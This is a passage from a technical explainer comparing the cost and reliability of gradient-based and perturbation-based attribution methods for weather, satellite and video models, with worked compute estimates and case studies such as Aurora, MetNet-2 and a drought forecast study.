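Koprolin and colleagues used 64 steps on Aurora, with a blurred copy of the weather as the baseline. The gap between the summed attributions and the total change in the forecast was below 1% in seven of nine test cases, 1.02% in an eighth and 2.97% in the ninth. The ninth was the only case in which they explained the forecast at a single point instead of an average over a box. The gap covers both of Aurora's input times, but the toolkit's maps show only the later one, so the attributions on a map need not add up to the total change.

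Individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the sum. A better check is to double the number of steps and compare the maps. Lucatelli and colleagues did this and found that the maps changed little after four steps. In the hurricane case, the maps from 4 and 64 steps closely resembled each other, apart from slightly smaller values in a few places on the rainfall map.

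On the satellite minicube, one gradient takes about 2.1 seconds, so Integrated Gradients with the nine steps used in the October 2024 study takes about 19 seconds. Hiding 42,048 patches one at a time would take 8.2 hours. With Integrated Gradients, all 48 explanations in the study would take about 15 minutes, and each would include a score for every one of the 43 million satellite values.

The difference is smaller on Aurora, but still large. Sixty-four steps take as long as 192 forecasts and cover all chosen variables and pressure levels at once, whereas RISE used up to 1,024 forecasts for a single variable.

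### When there are many outputs

A backward pass computes the gradient of one scalar target with respect to every input, while a perturbed run shows how changing one region or combination of regions affects every output. Perturbation can therefore be faster when the analyst wants to explain many outputs and needs to test only a few regions.

In the weather model of Lucatelli and colleagues, removing each of the 166 input fields in turn takes 167 forward passes, including one on the intact input, and shows how every field affects every variable at every point on the globe. One gradient takes as long as three forward passes, so computing gradients for 55 targets takes as long as 165 forward passes, and for 56 targets, 168. Perturbing whole fields is therefore faster than computing gradients for more than 55 targets, and it overtakes Integrated Gradients at a much smaller number of targets.

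| Gradient method | Forward passes per target | Removing 166 fields is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 3 | 56 targets |
| Integrated Gradients, 4 steps | 12 | 14 targets |
| Integrated Gradients, 8 steps | 24 | 7 targets |
| Integrated Gradients, 64 steps | 192 | 1 target |

These figures assume that the software repeats the forward pass for each target. If it keeps the intermediate results and runs only a new backward pass each time, the first row rises from 56 to 84 targets. A gradient method also shows which places mattered within each field, whereas removing a field gives one number for the whole globe.

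The same reversal can happen when many small regions each need a separate explanation. Computing one gradient for each of the 16,384 pixels in one forecast image of the minicube takes about 9.6 hours. Occlusion is slightly faster, because hiding the 42,048 patches takes 8.2 hours and covers all the pixels. If each pixel instead needs nine steps of Integrated Gradients, occlusion is faster for 1,558 or more pixels.

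Forward-mode differentiation works in the opposite direction, following a tiny change in one input through the model to find its effect on every output. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, calculating every derivative of a function with *n* inputs and *m* outputs takes a number of operations proportional to *n* in forward mode and to *m* in reverse mode. Forward mode is in effect an exact version of finite differences, so, like perturbation, it has the advantage when there are many outputs and few inputs.

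Averaging the outputs over a region into one scalar target avoids the problem, but it can hide opposite effects. If warm air in the west raises the forecast in one half of the region and lowers it equally in the other, the derivative of the average with respect to that air's temperature is zero.

### Memory and access to the model

During an ordinary forward pass, the processor can discard each layer's results once later layers no longer need them. The backward pass needs many of these results again. In the three-input example, it used the values of *v*, *a* and *b*. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains that reverse-mode differentiation generally needs these earlier results because the derivative of each operation usually depends on its inputs. In the worst case, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass.

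This limit matters for long series. The satellite team trained on series of 292 dates and could fit only one minicube in memory at a time. With all 495 dates, the stored results would take about 1.7 times as much space and might not fit. Adding steps to Integrated Gradients doesn't increase the memory needed, because the software can run them one after another and keep only a running total.

Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest. For a network that reads the 292 dates in order, the software could store the network's state at every 17th date, then rerun 17 dates at a time from the nearest stored state during the backward pass. It would hold roughly 35 dates' worth of results instead of 292. The recalculation would add about one extra forward pass, so nine steps would take about 25 seconds instead of 19.

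Rollouts also need more memory, because the backward pass has to go through every model step in the forecast, but this can be manageable. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) computed gradients through five successive one-hour forecasts on a laptop graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their model covers France and its surroundings with 512 by 640 points and 21 channels, or 6.9 million input values. Koprolin and colleagues also offer gradient methods, but not RISE, for rollouts of Aurora.

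Gradient methods do not work on a random forest, however much memory is available, because its output changes in jumps and so has no useful derivatives. Nor can the analyst run a backward pass through a commercial service that returns only forecasts.

The target has to be differentiable too. The number of grid cells with more than 10 millimetres of rain changes only in whole steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even if the weather model is smooth. A perturbation method can still use this target. For a gradient method, the analyst could use total rainfall instead, but that may depend on different inputs.

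### What the baseline decides

Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline as much as occlusion does. If an input value equals its baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero, so the value gets zero attribution however strongly the model responds to it. With average weather as the baseline, a place with average temperature always gets zero attribution. Broad weather patterns get little attribution when the baseline is a blurred copy of the input, because blurring hardly changes them.

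*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. They computed attributions against three baselines, each of which gave a valid answer to a different question. With a baseline of 0 °C everywhere, the attributions explained why the estimate was 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and were highest across the tropics and subtropics. With the average for 1850 to 1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. With the projected map for 2025, they explained a difference of only 0.3 °C and were small.

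The straight path can also pass through unrealistic inputs. The midpoint between a hurricane and the region's average weather is a storm with half the pressure drop and half the wind, a combination that may be physically inconsistent. The training data contained no such states, so the network's derivatives there may reveal little about how it handles real storms. Occlusion and LIME have the same problem with filled patches.

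### Sensitivity and attribution

A single gradient measures sensitivity, the change in the output per unit of change in the input. An attribution measures how much an input contributed to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Suppose a forecast rises by 5 for each unit of soil moisture and by 1 for each degree of temperature. On a day when soil moisture is normal and temperature is 10 degrees above normal, the forecast is still more sensitive to soil moisture, but the attributions relative to a normal day are 0 for soil moisture and 10 for temperature.

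The 2026 study *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested how far apart the two can be in a system where the right answers are known. It used the Lorenz-63 equations, a simplified, chaotic model of convection with three variables. The study trained a small network to predict the system's state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and the network's average error was 0.67%. Because the equations are known, the study could also calculate the true derivatives and put them into the same formulas as the network's.

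The seven explanation methods they compared fell into three groups:

- the plain gradient
- methods related to Input × Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the input's value
- methods with a chosen baseline, namely Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The signed scores of the first two groups were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to as much as 0.35. Each group agreed best with the physical reference built from its own formula. For all but one variant, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

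An analyst therefore cannot use a plain gradient as a quick approximation of Integrated Gradients. The analyst needs sensitivity to find where a better measurement would most improve a forecast, and attribution to find why this summer's forecast differs from a normal summer's. The first-order approximation described earlier estimates attribution because it multiplies the gradient by the difference from the baseline. Lucatelli and colleagues offer a version of this as the fast option in their tool, although its scores need not add up to the change in the output.

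The Lorenz study also found that the explanations matched the physics least where the network's forecasts were most accurate. On the wings of the butterfly, nearby paths stay close together, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong derivatives. Near the centre, where small differences grow quickly, forecast errors were larger, but the network's derivatives were closer to the true ones.

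An explanation that conflicts with physics may still correctly show that the network has learned something unphysical. But the mismatch means that good forecasts are weak evidence that a gradient map shows how the atmosphere works. The test had only three variables, and nobody has yet shown whether the same pattern holds for large weather models.

### When noise moves the map

Gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) starts from the finding that invisible changes to a photograph can drastically alter its Integrated Gradients map without changing the prediction. Averaging gradients along the path from baseline to input removes only part of this noise.

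The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients. Combining it with Integrated Gradients multiplies the number of passes. On the minicube, 20 noisy copies with nine steps each would need 180 gradients, which would take a little over six minutes, still far less than 8.2 hours.

Myana and colleagues avoid the additional passes. At each step along the path, they divide the change in the output among the inputs using weights that grow with the square of the derivative, and a setting keeps these weights from becoming too unequal. On photographs, the resulting maps were on average about 47 times as stable as those from the next-best method. However, the weights are never negative, so all inputs get shares of the same sign at each step. If humidity raised a rainfall forecast and wind lowered it, the map could not show these opposite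 effects.

In weather models, noise can also move the attributions to a different place. Essafouri and colleagues explained rainfall forecasts for Paris in terms of the west-to-east wind about 10 kilometres up. For 100 cases of heavy rain from 2023, they added noise to the wind field and measured how far the attributions moved. At noise levels that increased the forecast error by less than 1%, the centre of the attributions moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. The highest-scoring point moved by up to about 32 kilometres for a one-hour forecast and 115 kilometres for a five-hour forecast.

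One reason is max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so passes the derivative back only to that value. Suppose two neighbouring values are 5.0 and 4.9. If noise raises the second to 5.1, the output changes by only 0.1, but the whole derivative moves from the first value to the second. Attention layers can have a similar effect, because noise can change which parts of the map they use.

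Averaging such maps point by point blurs them. If one map has a single spot at 0 kilometres and another has it at 20, their average has two weaker spots. WassersteinGrad instead finds the map whose attribution has to move the least to match all the others, with each movement weighted by its squared distance. In this example, that map has a single spot at 10 kilometres.

| Method | Gradients per map | Time per map |
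|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 1 | 0.37 s |
| SmoothGrad | 20 | 7.42 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 | 8.78 s |
| WassersteinGrad | 20 | 14.60 s |

If a forward pass took a third as long as computing a single gradient, hiding each of the wind field's 327,680 points in turn would take about 11 hours.

WassersteinGrad's maps were much more stable than SmoothGrad's, but the evidence that they describe the model better is weaker. In a test that removed the highest-scoring points, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 for five-hour forecasts and SmoothGrad 0.757, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. WassersteinGrad's basic version also discards the sign of the attributions and spreads them over a larger area, which tends to make any map more stable.

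The noise in the displacement test was strong, with a standard deviation of at least a tenth of the wind field's full range. It affected only one of 21 channels, so the forecast error may have stayed low partly because the model relies little on that channel. Smaller, more realistic changes might move the attributions less.

Even so, the results suggest that a gradient map is less detailed than it looks. The grid points are 2.5 kilometres apart, so a shift of 10 to 15 kilometres covers four to six of them. An analyst can add up the attributions in larger blocks without running the model again. If the blocks had to be 115 kilometres wide to allow for the shifts in the five-hour forecasts, the map would have only about 150 blocks, fewer than the 200 or so regions that LIME used for each video in the 2024 comparison.

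## What can be explained in weather, satellite and video models

Researchers who explain large models usually ask which variable, area or month mattered, rather than which single value, because those answers take less computation and are easier to read. The October 2024 satellite study by Pellicer-Valero and colleagues shows how researchers arrive at these questions.

### What drove a drought forecast

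The study's network is a three-layer ConvLSTM with 768,000 parameters, which is small by current standards. It reads a minicube one date at a time and predicts the four satellite bands five days ahead. The team calculated a greenness index called kNDVI from the predicted red and near-infrared bands, then explained that index.

On minicubes from places outside its training data, the network explained 91% of the variance in greenness on average. The seasonal average explained 78%, and repeating the last cloud-free image explained 83%. A version trained to handle each pixel separately explained 90%, and one trained without memory of earlier dates explained 87%. The past therefore helped the forecast more than neighbouring pixels did, so for this network it is probably more useful to ask which dates mattered than exactly which locations did.

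The team tried two other gradient methods before settling on Integrated Gradients with nine steps. They applied it to a heatwave and drought that lasted from 23 September to 15 October 2020 and stretched from the Peruvian Amazon to south-eastern Brazil, with temperatures up to 10 degrees above normal. They chose 24 minicubes where the event lasted at least ten days, averaged the predicted greenness over the event dates and computed attributions for that average. They repeated this for the same period in 2019. Averaging the attributions over all places, dates and minicubes left one number per channel for each year, which reduced about two billion satellite scores, plus those for weather and land cover, to 134 numbers.

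In 2019, the leading weather inputs were the seasonal averages of air temperature and surface pressure. Higher temperatures raised the predicted greenness and higher pressure lowered it. During the heatwave, the leading inputs were the lowest anomalies of evaporation and of latent heat flux. Latent heat flux is the energy that evaporating water carries into the air, so these two inputs are nearly the same quantity in different units, and I would count them as one finding about evaporation. The team could not say with confidence whether evaporation raised or lowered the forecast, because each input is the minimum over five days.

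Red and near-infrared were the most important satellite channels in both years, as expected, since the index is calculated from them. Their seasonal averages mattered much less during the heatwave. Natural vegetation cover raised the forecast in 2019 and lowered it in 2020, which the team tentatively attributed to vegetation having died.

The team also plotted the full attributions for one minicube in Paraguay, where the signs flipped two to three weeks before the dates being explained. They suggest that the flip might show when the drought began to develop. Averaging over dates cancels such opposite signs, so a variable that mattered throughout can end up with a score near zero.

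Averaging over dates also favours inputs with a long, weak influence. An input that scores 0.01 on each of 100 dates ranks above one that scores 0.2 on three dates. In the Paraguay minicube, attributions for the seasonal averages reached far back in time, while current weather mattered only on the last few dates. Current weather also became less important during the event, which fits poorly with the average over 24 minicubes.

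The comparison between years is more trustworthy than the ranking within a year because both years were averaged the same way. It is reasonable evidence that the network relied on different inputs during the heatwave, but weaker evidence about droughts in general, since it covers one event and uses a single earlier year as the normal baseline.

Pellicer-Valero and colleagues published the study as a journal article in *Earth's Future* in September 2025.

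### More scores than anyone can read

Pellicer-Valero and colleagues wrote of the full maps that "the complexity makes the analysis extremely hard", and they took this as support for averaging. With 292 dates and nine channels, one explanation consists of 2,628 maps. About 1,800 of them come before the October 2020 target and so are not blank. Computing them takes about 19 seconds, but an analyst would need five hours to look at each for ten seconds. Gradient methods therefore remove the limit on computing time but not the limit on how many maps an analyst can examine.

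In *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks*, Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) presented MetNet-2, a Google model that predicts rain over an area of 512 by 512 kilometres at one-kilometre resolution. Its output has 262,144 pixels, each of which could have its own set of attribution maps. They considered it "humanly impossible" to make sense of them all, so they summed the Integrated Gradients scores into a single value for each input variable.

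The summary still showed that vorticity, a measure of how strongly the air rotates, had little importance in the upper atmosphere for forecasts a few hours ahead and much more for forecasts twelve hours ahead. This agrees with a standard theory in which upper-level rotation accompanies rising air below, which creates favorable conditions for rain.

More recent tools keep some of the maps but help the user choose among them. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli et al., October 2026) adds up the absolute scores in each of the 166 input fields and ranks the fields by their share of the total. The user then opens the maps for two fields at a time. Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation that affects the satellite averages, but it loses the direction of the effect.

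Lucatelli and colleagues used the ranking to investigate a bad rainfall forecast for Hurricane Laura. For temperature, which the model predicted well, the same temperature field six hours earlier, close to the target point, was by far the most important input. For rainfall, the inputs were nearly equal in importance. Pressure patterns and temperatures higher in the atmosphere ranked highest, moisture and wind hardly appeared, and earlier rainfall was not in the top ten. They suspect that the model was predicting rain from the large-scale weather pattern, but present this as a hypothesis to test, which seems right for a single forecast.

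A summary of many maps can also answer a question that no single map could. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) worked with South Korea's meteorological institute on a network that predicts rain one to six hours ahead from radar images. They averaged the attribution maps of 75 cases and found that the network used information from within about 150 kilometres of the target. A storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so they concluded that the network's predictions for three hours ahead or more may be guesses.

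Their individual maps were harder to use. In one case, the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's range, most likely because the storm was moving in from outside it. The team regarded this pattern as an artefact. The users in the study preferred intuitive explanations to algorithmic ones, even for examples that should have been easy to recognise.

### Forecasts made of many steps

Aurora advances six hours per step, so a 30-hour rollout takes five steps, and each perturbed input has to pass through all five. This is why Koprolin and colleagues did not apply RISE or ViT-CX to rollouts. ViT-CX groups places that the model represents similarly and hides one group at a time.

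We can estimate the difference from the settings in their single-step tests. RISE handles one variable at a time, so explaining five variables with 1,024 masks each takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 rollouts, or 25,600 model steps.

Integrated Gradients covers all five variables together. The software computes each lead time separately, starting from the original input, so the five lead times take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 model steps for each point on the path. With 64 points, and a forward and backward pass counted as three forward passes, the total is 64 × 15 × 3 = 2,880 forward passes, about a ninth of the total for RISE.

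The advantage shrinks for longer forecasts if the analyst wants an explanation at every lead time, because a perturbed rollout to the last lead time also produces the forecasts for all the earlier ones. The same set of masks can therefore be used for all of them.

Ten days is a common forecast length. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes an international comparison of AI and physics-based weather models that uses ten-day global forecasts with output every six hours, and an optional extension to 15 days. The table assumes a model that also takes six-hour steps.

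| What the analyst explains | Integrated Gradients | RISE, five variables |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours ahead only | 960 | 25,600 |
| All 5 lead times up to 30 hours | 2,880 | 25,600 |
| 10 days ahead only | 7,680 | 204,800 |
| All 40 lead times up to 10 days | 157,440 | 204,800 |
| All 60 lead times up to 15 days | 351,360 | 307,200 |

For one lead time, Integrated Gradients needs only a small fraction of the computation that RISE does. RISE would need slightly less for all 60 lead times, but few analysts would want 60 sets of maps. The backward pass through 40 steps would probably need checkpointing to fit in memory.

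RISE takes a lot of compute here because it uses so many masks, but other perturbation methods need far fewer runs. Hiding each of the five variables everywhere, in turn, takes five altered rollouts and one intact one, or 30 model steps, and shows how much each variable matters at all five lead times. If ViT-CX used 50 groups per variable, it would need 250 altered rollouts, or 1,250 steps, less than half as many as Integrated Gradients.

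Koprolin and colleagues used a rollout to see which areas influenced their humidity forecast for Zurich. At the first step, these areas lay near the city. At longer lead times, the attributions there faded, and stronger ones appeared over western France and northern Spain. The wind was blowing from there towards Zurich, so the model may have been tracking the incoming air.

Agreement with the wind makes this plausible but does not confirm it. An analyst could test it with two rollouts, hiding the area over France and Spain in one and an equally large area elsewhere in the other. At five steps per rollout, the test would take 10 model steps, or 15 including the forecast with nothing hidden.

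Such tests matter more for rollouts because the maps get less reliable with each step. In the French weather model that Essafouri and colleagues studied, noise moved the strongest attribution more than three times as far in five-hour forecasts as in one-hour forecasts. They also compared removing the highest-scoring points with removing random ones, and on this test Integrated Gradients fell from 0.810 for one-hour forecasts to 0.739 for five-hour forecasts (higher is better).

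### Checking a gradient map

Deletion tests check a gradient map by altering inputs and rerunning the model, so they are perturbation methods too. They can take more computation than the map. Essafouri and colleagues removed between 1% and 15% of the points in steps of one percentage point and used five random masks at each level for comparison. That implies 90 altered rollouts per map, or 450 model steps for a five-hour forecast. The map, with 20 gradients, takes about as much computation as 300 model steps.

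Lucatelli and colleagues had about 4.8 million input values, so they removed them in batches spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the number of removed values doubled each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), 23 runs would be enough to go from one value to most of the input.

The procedure has a few steps:

1. Rank all the input values by the size of their attribution.
2. Set the top-ranked values to their average in the training data and run the model.
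3. Record how far the forecast at the target point moves, in standard deviations of the target variable.
4. Repeat with larger batches.
5. Compare the result with removing values in random order (three times) and in order of how large the input fields are.

The target variable's own previous value at the target point was never removed. The model copies that value into its output, so removing it changes the forecast a lot, and any ranking that put it first would have looked good.

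With batches that double in size, the five orderings take 115 runs per target. This spacing makes the test very sensitive to the top of the ranking, because going from one value to ten counts as much as going from 100,000 to a million. It is a weak check of whether the value ranked 50,000th should be above the one ranked 60,000th.

A second test removed whole fields, starting with those with the largest attribution shares. A third removed each of the 166 fields on its own and measured how well the resulting changes correlated with the fields' attribution shares. This test is ordinary occlusion with very large regions and takes 167 runs.

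Lucatelli and colleagues ran the tests on the hurricane forecast, on 50 random targets and on the 50 targets with the largest errors. Removing values or fields in the order given by Integrated Gradients generally changed the forecast more than removing them in the other orders. The attribution shares also predicted the effect of removing a field better than the size of the field's values did. Multiplying a single gradient by the input also did well, which supports using it as a quick first look.

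These results are good evidence that the ranking of fields reflects what the model uses. They probably slightly overstate how well Integrated Gradients works, because the tests replaced removed values with the same kind of average that the method used as its baseline.

The third test also doesn't show which places matter. To find out, an analyst could divide the globe into 48 blocks and hide one block at a time in each of the three top-ranked fields. That would take 144 runs, slightly fewer than the test of whole fields.

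The same kind of check would be practical for the satellite study. Its network has 67 input channels, and at 0.7 seconds per run, hiding each one in turn over the whole minicube would take about 47 seconds. One run gives the forecasts for both 2019 and 2020, so all 24 minicubes would take about 19 minutes. This would test the study's main finding, that evaporation became a leading predictor during the heatwave. The analyst should hide evaporation and latent heat flux together, because the network could otherwise recover the hidden information from whichever one remained.

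Espeholt and colleagues used a test that required much more computation. They ranked 612 atmospheric variables, then retrained MetNet-2 with only the top 260, 150 or 100. Training took about 48 hours on 64 chips. Forecasts got worse as variables were removed, especially at longer lead times, so even low-ranked variables carried useful information. The experiment cannot show that the ranking was right without a comparison against randomly chosen variables.

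Another check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the model has learned. Koprolin and colleagues did this 15 times with Aurora, and the maps from Integrated Gradients, RISE and ViT-CX all became nearly uniform. A map can pass this check and still be wrong, so the check complements deletion tests but cannot replace them.

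### Attention scores for video

Attention weights offer a quicker way to explain video transformers, without masks or gradients. The model already calculates these weights in every layer to determine how much information each patch of the video takes from the others. *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) averages the weights from the last layer of TimeSformer to score every patch in every frame. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so a single forward pass gives 1,568 scores for an eight-frame clip.

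| Method | Time per clip | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (STAA) | 0.16 s | Every patch in every frame |
| SHAP | 5.59 s | Eight time segments |
| LIME | 46.83 s | Areas within selected frames |

The comparison is not entirely direct, because Wang and Liu ran LIME on an image transformer that processes one frame at a time, not on the video model, and used 1,000 masks for each selected frame. The times are still a fair indication of how much faster it is to read existing numbers than to run LIME.

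The quality scores are harder to interpret. Wang and Liu measured faithfulness by removing the parts that each method ranked highest. Raw attention weights scored 0.19 and SHAP scored 0.77. Attention scored 0.84 after a filter set all but the strongest weights in each frame to zero. Wang and Liu say a high score means that the removal changed the prediction a lot, but their published formula is one minus the change, which gives a high score when the prediction hardly changes. If they used the formula as printed, the raw weights found the parts that mattered most, and the filter made attention less faithful.

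A second measure tested whether removing more of the top-ranked parts changed the output more. The filtered weights did best, at 0.85, compared with −0.54 for SHAP and −0.41 for LIME. But a random ranking might also do well, because removing more of a video usually changes the output more.

A more basic objection to attention scores is that they show how heavily a layer weights each patch, but not what the patch contributes to the output. Suppose a layer gives patch A a weight of 0.9 and patch B a weight of 0.1, and the quantity that decides the class is 0 in A and 5 in B. A then adds nothing to the output and B adds 0.5, although A has nine times the attention.

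By the last layer, each patch's representation also contains information from other patches, so a high weight there does not necessarily point to what was originally at that position. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show that something counted against a class. They are also the same for every class, so the maps for "bowling" and "batting" would be identical.

Attention scores are therefore best used to suggest which parts of a video to hide. Testing the ten highest-scoring areas takes ten runs.

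### Long videos and models that answer in words

The November 2026 method that uses separate masks for areas and frames took about 12 seconds to explain an eight-frame clip, and many videos are far longer.

An hour of video at one frame per second has 3,600 frames. Hiding them one at a time would take 3,600 model runs and might find nothing, because the frames before and after usually show the same scene. Hiding one minute at a time takes 60 runs and also removes the neighbouring frames. An analyst could then hide each frame of the most important minute, for a total of 120 runs, although this can miss an event that the video shows twice.

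Attention weights become difficult to read for an hour of video. At one frame per second and 196 patches per frame, an hour has 705,600 patches. If each attended to all the others, every attention head (one of the parallel sets of weights in a layer) would produce a table of about 500 billion weights, or about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. Models for long videos avoid this by shortening the input or restricting attention, which leaves the analyst fewer or coarser weights to read.

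Video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words, have many outputs as well as many inputs. The scalar target can be the probability of one word in the answer, so a 50-word answer has 50 targets. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each word. If each gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes, explaining all 50 words takes the equivalent of 150 forward passes, or 3,000 for Integrated Gradients with 20 steps.

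With perturbation, the analyst can feed the original answer back in with the altered video and get the probability of every word in that answer from a single forward pass. Hiding each minute of the hour-long video in turn takes 61 runs, including one with the unaltered video, and shows which minutes each of the 50 words depended on. This takes less compute than calculating even one gradient per word. A gradient method becomes worthwhile when the analyst wants to know which part of the picture mattered, or cares about only one word.

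### Matching the question to the method

The minicube times in the table use the earlier estimates of 0.7 seconds for a forward pass and 2.1 seconds for a gradient.

| Question | Affordable method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variable? | Hide each variable everywhere, and hide related ones together | 167 runs on the 1.5-degree weather model; 47 seconds per minicube | Does not show where or when |
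| Which area? | Hide large blocks, or add up Integrated Gradients scores within blocks | 64 blocks in 45 seconds per minicube; 192 forward-pass equivalents on Aurora | Blocks can contain opposite effects that cancel |
| Which period? | Hide several dates or a stretch of video at a time | 73 periods in 51 seconds per minicube; 60 one-minute segments of an hour-long video | Misses information that other periods repeat |
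| Which exact value? | Integrated Gradients, followed by hiding the areas it ranks highest | 43 million scores in 19 seconds per minicube | Single scores are unreliable, and deletion tests can check only groups of them |
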